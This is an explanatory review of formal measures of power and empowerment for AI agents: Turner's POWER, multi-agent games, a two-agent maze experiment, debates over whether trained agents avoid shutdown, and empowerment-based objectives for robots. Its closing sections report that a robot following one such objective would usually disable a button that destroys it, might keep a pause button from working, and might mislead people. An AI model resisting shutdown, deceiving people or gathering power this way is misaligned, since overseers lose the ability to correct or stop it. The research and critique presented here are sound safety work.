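Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER to examine the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. The capitals distinguish it from the everyday word. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number of points to each state of the environment. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, because points earned one step later count γ times as much. If V_R(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R could collect from state s, then

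POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the points for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent controls a lamp that is now red, and at each step it chooses whether the lamp will be red or blue next. In one version, the agent can keep the lamp either colour for as long as it likes. In the other, blue lasts only one step before the lamp turns red again. The table compares both versions with an agent that is permanently off, with a random reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

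| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent off | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue lasts one step | 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Either colour can last | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

One random reward averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3. When blue lasts only one step, an agent that prefers blue can have it only every other step. This limit matters more when the agent cares more about the future.

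Empowerment is the same for both lamps, whatever the lookahead, because the agent can always produce either colour at the last step. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for ignoring what happens before the last step. In one of their examples, it keeps alternating between two values as the lookahead grows. They accept that counting whole sequences of states might solve this. A sensor that recorded three successive colours would give the agent 3 bits of empowerment if either colour could last and 2.32 bits if blue could not last.

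Measuring POWER requires choosing a discount rate instead of a lookahead, and possible goals instead of a sensor. An agent that cannot see the lamp has no empowerment over it, but its POWER is unchanged. If the only possible goal were to be off, the off state would have the highest POWER. POWER also includes good luck, so an agent that is off and controls nothing still scores 0.50.

### Several players

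Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, with Alexander Turner as mentor. The definition holds the other players' strategies fixed and asks how well one player could do in reply:

POWER of player i = average over i's possible goals of [the highest expected reward that i could get by choosing its own action]

The staircase lamp has two switches and is on when they differ. Suppose A gets a point if the lamp is on and B gets a point if it is off. This is a constant-sum game, because the rewards always add up to one. If both players always leave their switches down, the lamp is off and B gets the point. But A could get it by raising its switch, so each player has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can average more than half a point, so each has a POWER of 1/2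 and the total is 1.

Stavrianos proved that in any constant-sum game, the players' total POWER is at least the constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, at least one player is making a mistake, and the total counts the same reward twice, once for the player who could get it by correcting the mistake and once for the opponent who benefits from the mistake. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, both may have the power to win, even though they can't both win.

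Stavrianos took this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as players improve. But the theorem assumes that the players' rewards conflict, so it cannot show that rivalry arises without conflicting goals. A commenter on the post found the result fairly obvious. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to stay constant whatever the players did, and that the theorem had surprised him.

In other games, the total has no such limit. If A and B both want the lamp on and leave their switches down, either could turn it on alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, each always has as much POWER as if the others did what that player wanted. The lamp example shows that this requires coordination. If both players choose at random, the lamp is on half the time and neither can improve on that alone, so each has a POWER of only 1/2. A follow-up post,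 *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games and games with identical rewards as the two ends of a scale.

The definition also depends on what the other players do, as empowerment does. Turner first considered measuring what a player could achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop it, but decided this was not quite right. The version he and Stavrianos chose leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver can force the other to swerve by visibly tearing off the steering wheel.

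### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested whether agents with unrelated goals become rivals. They placed two agents in a maze with 31 open cells, giving 961 combinations of positions. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster.

The researchers independently drew a random reward function for each agent. They trained H to do as well as possible while A moved at random, then froze H's behaviour and trained A against it. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions. Their version of POWER is each agent's average discounted reward, calculated from every combination of positions. For H, it measures how well the frozen behaviour works once A has adapted to it, rather than the best that H could do. In this respect it resembles effective empowerment.

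Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the combinations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' POWER always rises and falls together, and a correlation of −1 would mean that one agent's POWER always rises as the other's falls.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
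| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. In an earlier test on a three-by-three grid, the researchers found a correlation of about −0.5 when the two agents' goals were unrelated. The correlation rose to zero when the goals matched in about one draw in five, and to 1 when they always matched.

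The correlations in the first column are negative even though agents that can share a cell cannot block each other. This is because each reward depends on the positions of both agents, so when A moves, the rewards available to H change throughout the maze, even though the two agents' preferences are unrelated. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation would be zero. These results therefore do not show that sharing a space is enough to make agents rivals when each one's rewards depend only on its own position.

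The second column adds physical interference by banning the agents from sharing a cell. Among short-sighted agents, the ban made the correlation less negative, because both agents had more POWER apart than side by side. This doesn't mean that H gained control, since the correlation measures whether the same positions suit both agents, not how much POWER they have. Harris and Suo compared two arrangements of the agents. The ban lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 when A stood beside it and could block its way, but hardly changed it when A was further off.

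Far-sighted agents became stronger rivals when they could block each other. A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was much lower there. This advantage appeared abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9. H had learned its behaviour while A moved at random, so it could not learn to avoid the corridor. An agent that could adapt to A might lose less POWER.

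Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal and call for a more systematic study. They released their software, POWERplay, so that others could extend the work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites POWERplay as a way to measure incentives to seek power, including among several agents, but does not extend the maze experiments. No later study seems to have repeated those experiments with goals that concern only an agent's own position.

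### Do random goals predict trained agents?

POWER averages over many possible goals, but a trained agent has particular ones. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, it is optimal under most reward functions to keep options open. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to different states. For example, an agent that can be off, keep a lamp red or keep it blue, and values these at 3, 2 and 1, will choose to be off. But there are six ways to assign the three values, and in four of them the agent prefers to stay on.

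Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values and is not influenced by the other assignments. When someone helps an old lady across the street, it isn't luck that they lack the reversed values that would favour robbing her, because upbringing and learning made those values unlikely. Training might do the same for an artificial agent, in which case we could predict little about its behaviour by counting assignments.

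Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten dreams and two lamp colours, ten of every twelve assignments put the highest value on a dream, so by the same argument most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. That would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if most agents would not do this, because all the dreams are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to whether agents avoid being turned off.

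There are two main replies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency extends to imperfect agents, as long as changing an agent's settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. This doesn't establish which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address that question more directly. An agent that never encounters shutdown in training learns nothing about the value of shutdown. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state it never visited would therefore leave its training rewards unchanged. Under their assumptions, the goals that fit the training data still tend to favour avoiding shutdown.

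That narrows the goals to those that training leaves open, though Thorstad would still expect a capable learner to rule out many of them. Turner has since added a separate warning to Stavrianos's post, saying he now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as an agent's goals. Rewards shape the agent during training, he argues, but need not become its goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), partly a response to Thorstad's earlier work, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each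 of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first situation because it can be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of getting that outcome is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Empowerment is 0.58 bits in the first situation and 0.21 in the second, so an empowerment maximiser would choose the first whatever its designers wanted it to achieve.

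The objection to random goals has less force against agents built to maximise empowerment, because they seek options by design and would enter Dreamland if they could tell the dreams apart. For other agents, there is still no established link between keeping options open and taking them from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad notes an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The game adversary that healed the player kept them alive for a similar reason.

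### Where the two measures agree

Empowerment and POWER both fall when one agent blocks another. The table uses the earlier small grid, where a second agent stands beside the first. It lists one-step empowerment and the POWER of an agent that cares only about the next step and has a random reward for each cell.

| Position of the first agent | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.32 | 0.83 |
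| Open floor, second agent on an adjacent cell | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Corner, second agent on one exit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two measures rank the positions in the same order, and under both the cornered agent loses more than the agent on open floor. Under both measures, agents can also share an environment without conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings that one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and would have full empowerment if the others stayed silent. They become rivals once they want different toppings and stop giving way.

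## Can a different objective stop agents taking control from one another?

A different objective can remove an agent's reason to take control from others, but every objective researchers have proposed has drawbacks. Maximising the sum of all agents' empowerment can still favour whichever agent already has the most. Protecting the least empowered agent requires comparing one agent's bits of empowerment with another's, but agents with different bodies and sensors have no natural common scale.

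### Two layouts for a workshop

Suppose agents A and B share a workshop that can have either of two layouts. In the first, A has 6 bits of empowerment and B has 1, written (6, 1). In the second, each has 3 bits, written (3, 3).

| Objective | Value for (6, 1) | Value for (3, 3) | Better layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's empowerment | 6 | 3 | (6, 1) |
| B's empowerment | 1 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | (6, 1) |
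| Minimum | 1 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Product | 6 | 9 | (3, 3) |
| Joint capacity, if the agents do not interfere | 7 | 6 | (6, 1) |

Making both agents altruistic instead of selfish would not stop them from disagreeing. The altruistic pendulum of Shah and colleagues helped its neighbour to stand up by maximising only the neighbour's empowerment. If A and B both followed this rule, A would choose (3, 3) and B would choose (6, 1).

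The sum is higher for the unequal layout because bits are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options. A's 64 options and B's 2 make 128 combinations, while 8 options each make 64. Joint capacity treats the pair as one agent and counts the same combinations, so it equals the sum unless the agents interfere with each other. If both agents flip the switches of the XOR lamp at random, the pair still has a joint capacity of one bit, although neither agent has any control. The sum would at least reflect that loss, and using it as the objective did protect bystanders in the trial by Yang and colleagues, though the user was somewhat worse off.

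The minimum depends only on the agent with the least empowerment. It is the same for (1, 1) as for (6, 1), so it gives no reason to help A even when B would lose nothing. The product depends on both agents, but it can't distinguish between outcomes in which one of them has no empowerment. In the earlier example where the boat costs all eight coins, the pair has (1, 0) if one agent gets the coins and (0, 0) if they split them. The minimum and the product are zero in both cases, so neither gives a reason to let anyone buy the boat.

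### Comparing one agent's bits with another's

An agent with 16 distinguishable actions can have up to 4 bits of empowerment per step, while an agent with two can have at most 1. Even when both are completely free to use their bodies as they like, an objective that sums their empowerment counts the first agent's freedom four times as much as the second's.

Suppose A has the 16 actions, B has the two, and they share a workbench that only one of them can use at each step. The table shows how each rule would divide the time.

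| Rule | A's share of the time | A's average (bits per step) | B's average (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All | 4.00 | 0 |
| Joint capacity | 8/9 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| Product | 1/2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 1/5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The row for joint capacity assumes that a single operator chooses among all 18 actions and that everyone can see which agent acted.

Under the sum, B never gets to use the workbench. The minimum gives B four times as much time as A to make up for B's simpler body. The product divides the time equally no matter how many actions each agent has, because multiplying one agent's bits by a constant multiplies every possible product by the same constant. A designer who does not know how to convert A's bits into B's might therefore prefer the product.

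Another remedy is to divide each agent's empowerment by the maximum it could have with its present equipment, so that every agent scores between 0 and 1. But a person who can operate only a single switch would then count as fully empowered whenever the switch worked, so an assistant would have no reason to offer a better device.

### Rewarding learned agents for influence

Some researchers have added empowerment to an existing task instead of using it to settle conflicts. Agents that learn a task together may come to rely on what their partners usually do, and then fail when a partner changes. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent this by rewarding agents for reacting to each other.

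They added one of two empowerment terms to the task reward. The first was a version of transfer empowerment that runs from one agent's action to another agent's next action, so it is high only if the second agent would respond to the first. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so for larger groups they used the capacity of the channel from all the agents' actions to the next state. They call this joint empowerment, and it is not the sum of the agents' individual empowerment.

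The study compared these agents with agents trained by three other methods. DDPG is a standard method in which each agent learns from its own observations. MADDPG also uses the other agents' observations during training. The third method rewards social influence, the mutual information between the actions that agents actually take. That reward falls to zero if an agent settles on a single action, even if it is the best one. Transfer empowerment does not have this problem because it measures how the partner would respond to other actions.

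In the first task, a speaker guided a listener to one of several landmarks. The easy version had three landmarks and three symbols, while the hard version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles the listener could not see. In the second task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. In the third task, three simulated cars had to stay on the road and avoid each other. All figures in the table are percentages.

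| Result | DDPG | MADDPG | Social influence | Transfer empowerment | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener reached the target, easy version | 32.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 91.1 | – |
| Listener reached the target, hard version | 30.1 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Three agents covered the landmarks | 69.3 | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| Collisions while covering the landmarks | 50.0 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
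| Car collisions at junctions | – | 12.7 | – | – | 5.6 |
| Car collisions among obstacles | – | 31.9 | – | – | 12.4 |

Transfer empowerment made no difference in the easy version, where a fixed symbol for each landmark is enough, but helped a lot in the hard one. Joint capacity reduced collisions because it is low where agents have little room to move. In one example, an agent went to a landmark further from its partner instead of the nearest one.

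The tables give averages without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much the results varied between training runs. All the tasks were also cooperative, so the empowerment term was never tested where one agent's interests conflicted with another's. The study shows that the term can improve coordination, but not that it can stop agents from taking control from each other.

In their 2022 follow-up, van der Heiden and colleagues dropped joint capacity and kept transfer empowerment. They used three speaker-listener tasks. In the two harder ones, the landmarks had no colours and there were more landmarks than symbols, so the speaker had to watch the listener and steer it instead of naming a landmark.

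### Influence that does the other agent no good

Both studies point out that the measure ignores whether a reaction is good. If the speaker's symbols reliably sent the listener to the wrong landmarks, transfer empowerment would be just as high. The task reward has to rule this out, so an agent without a task has no such check. Someone who can make a colleague flinch by shouting influences the colleague without benefiting them.

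The same problem affects an agent's influence over its own surroundings. If a lift is rewired so that every button reliably takes people to the wrong floor, a passenger with three floors to choose from still has 1.58 bits of empowerment, but pressing the button for the floor they want never gets them there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for goal revelation, their term for the information that events give about which goal a person was pursuing. Relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged, even if the person now fails at every goal.

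The proof assumes that the person's habits stay fixed, but a real passenger would soon learn the new wiring. The harm from rewiring therefore depends on how quickly people can adapt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment, goal revelation and the ability to achieve goals in randomly generated environments that excluded such traps. The three measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

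### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Robots cannot reliably interpret words such as "harm", which people argue about in court, so Salge and Polani proposed a mathematical substitute in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*.

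They replaced the first law with the human's empowerment, which falls if the human is injured, trapped or obstructed. They replaced the second with transfer empowerment from the human to the robot, which rewards the robot for reacting reliably, so the human could learn which gestures produce which reactions. They replaced the third with the robot's own empowerment, which falls to zero if the robot stops working.

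One of their simulations shows how the first term can lead a robot to help a person without being programmed to do so. A laser beam stopped the person from crossing a room but could not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and blocked it, but only if the person was close enough to cross within the lookahead. The robot therefore had a reason to help only when its help was immediately useful.

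The dependence on lookahead is also a weakness. Salge and Polani note that laws often restrict people's freedom now to prevent damage later, as environmental rules do. A robot with a short lookahead would count such a rule only as a loss of freedom. The robot also needs to recognise humans and model what they can do and perceive. If the human could sense everything the robot senses, the second term would add nothing, because the human's empowerment would already cover it.

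The three terms also have to be weighted against each other, as with the game companion. Salge and Polani expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, but they do not say how much more. They illustrate the problem with a robot that can save every other robot on Earth by giving one person a scratch. Asimov's laws forbid the scratch. A weighted sum could allow it, but the weights would be arbitrary. As an alternative to weights, they suggest a long enough lookahead, which would count the options that people would lose in a world without robots.

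They present the proposal as a heuristic, not a complete account of how a robot ought to behave, and acknowledge that it is not yet a true theory of empowerment for several agents. It covers only one human and one robot, so it does not protect bystanders. Its open-loop calculation also does not let the human and robot respond to each other partway through a sequence of actions.

### Protecting a person's last choice

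In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an objective for robots that serve many people. They object that plain empowerment ignores people's goals and mistakes, and has no rule for combining several people's interests.

Their measure starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for human error. The person's power, in bits, is

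W = log₂ of the sum of V² over all the goals

Squaring the probabilities makes measured power higher when outcomes are more reliable. If someone can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit of power. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

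The robot then combines everyone's power. In the current version, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξW) over all the people

where ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. They derive this form from a list of conditions. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Adding an all-powerful person should not change the total at all.

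If the agents' bits stand for power, then with ξ = 1 the workshop's unequal layout scores 0.96 and the equal one scores 2.00. Starting from (6, 1), another bit for A would raise the score by only 0.02, whereas another bit for B would raise it by 0.96. The formula also gives a sensibly higher score when one person can buy the boat than when nobody can. However, aversion to inequality does not remove the problem of comparing bits between agents. At the shared workbench, the formula gives A three fifths of the time because each turn adds four times as many bits to A's average as to B's.

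Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 so that no gain for another person could justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum inside the logarithm is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1. The other person's term is always above 0, so the sum exceeds 1 and the score falls however much the other person gains.

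This protection weakens as the group grows. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one loses everything and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which is lower, and therefore better. In the 2026 version, a person's last bit is safe from the gains of k others who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that value, the formula is almost the same as the minimum, so it nearly ignores everyone except the person with the least power.

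The measure of long-term power adds up these scores over time, giving less weight to later times and penalising uneven or uncertain power. The robot usually takes actions that lead to high long-term power but does not fully maximise it, because the measure may leave out something important.

### What such a robot would do

Allowing for human error changes what counts as help. If a person is about 7.4 times as likely to press the button they want as any particular wrong one, the best number of buttons is about six, because more buttons offer more goals but also more ways to make a mistake. A robot that maximised plain empowerment would add as many buttons as it could. If people give the wrong order one time in ten, the robot that allows for error would ask them to confirm an order once before carrying it out.

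The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the experiment could not test how the robot would divide power between people.

Heitzig and Potham also identify worrying incentives. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It would generally leave a pause button working, but might not if people were likely to use it often or depended heavily on the robot. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them to coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

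They reply that these things would happen only when they increased human power as the formula measures it, so they may not be undesirable. This is convincing only if the formula and the robot's model of the world are right, and a destroy button is most useful when they are wrong. Two more practical suggestions are to penalise the robot for false beliefs it causes, and to make it plan as if it might start acting randomly or against people's interests at any time. The second would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

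Someone also has to write the list of goals. When power is measured by counting goals instead of actions, a person does not count as more powerful merely for having more buttons to press. But if the list treats each of ten chairs in a room as a separate goal, anyone who can enter the room counts as more powerful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot with this kind of objective could exploit the choice of goals, and they do not claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, and note that using it on a large scale would require deciding who counts as human.

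### Could selfish agents serve the group anyway?

All these proposals assume that selfish agents need a new objective. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that they may only need to look further ahead. On this view, agents that depend on each other can reach more futures by pooling resources and information. Restricting others may bring a short-term gain but leave everyone more vulnerable, so protecting another agent's options can be a stable way to protect one's own.

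This is plausible for agents that need each other, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to protect one it doesn't need. Even a useful agent may not be free, as when the game adversary kept its victim alive but trapped.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, is more cautious. It says that agents who each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise the group's joint empowerment. Drawing on biology, it suggests that selfish agents might compete, dominate each other, stop communicating or cooperate. Communication existed long before complex multicellular life, which also required cells to stick together, specialise and limit conflict. This analogy is not experimental evidence, but it fits Capdepuy's simulated crowd, where selfish agents had less than half the empowerment of agents that followed a rule chosen for the group.

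The agenda's communication examples show how selfish agents might affect each other. If simultaneous messages interfere, agents may learn to take turns, which helps them all. But if each message uses scarce energy, an agent may stop replying, which lowers its partner's empowerment.

In another example, one agent sends a random symbol and the other always sends it back. The first agent cannot know the reply before it chooses a symbol, but its choice fully determines the reply. With 16 symbols, this gives it 4 bits of empowerment. The agents could take turns choosing and exchange meaningless messages forever, each with 4 bits on its turn. If we score the pair as (4, 4), its sum, minimum and product are all higher than for either workshop layout. A fairer way of combining bits would give these agents no reason to do anything useful.

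The agenda suggests broadcasting the average of all the agents' messages to the whole group, as hormones carry signals through a body. The agenda does not yet include a test of whether this would help selfish agents organise themselves. In a group of 100, each agent's message would make up only a hundredth of the average, so no single agent would have much control over the broadcast.
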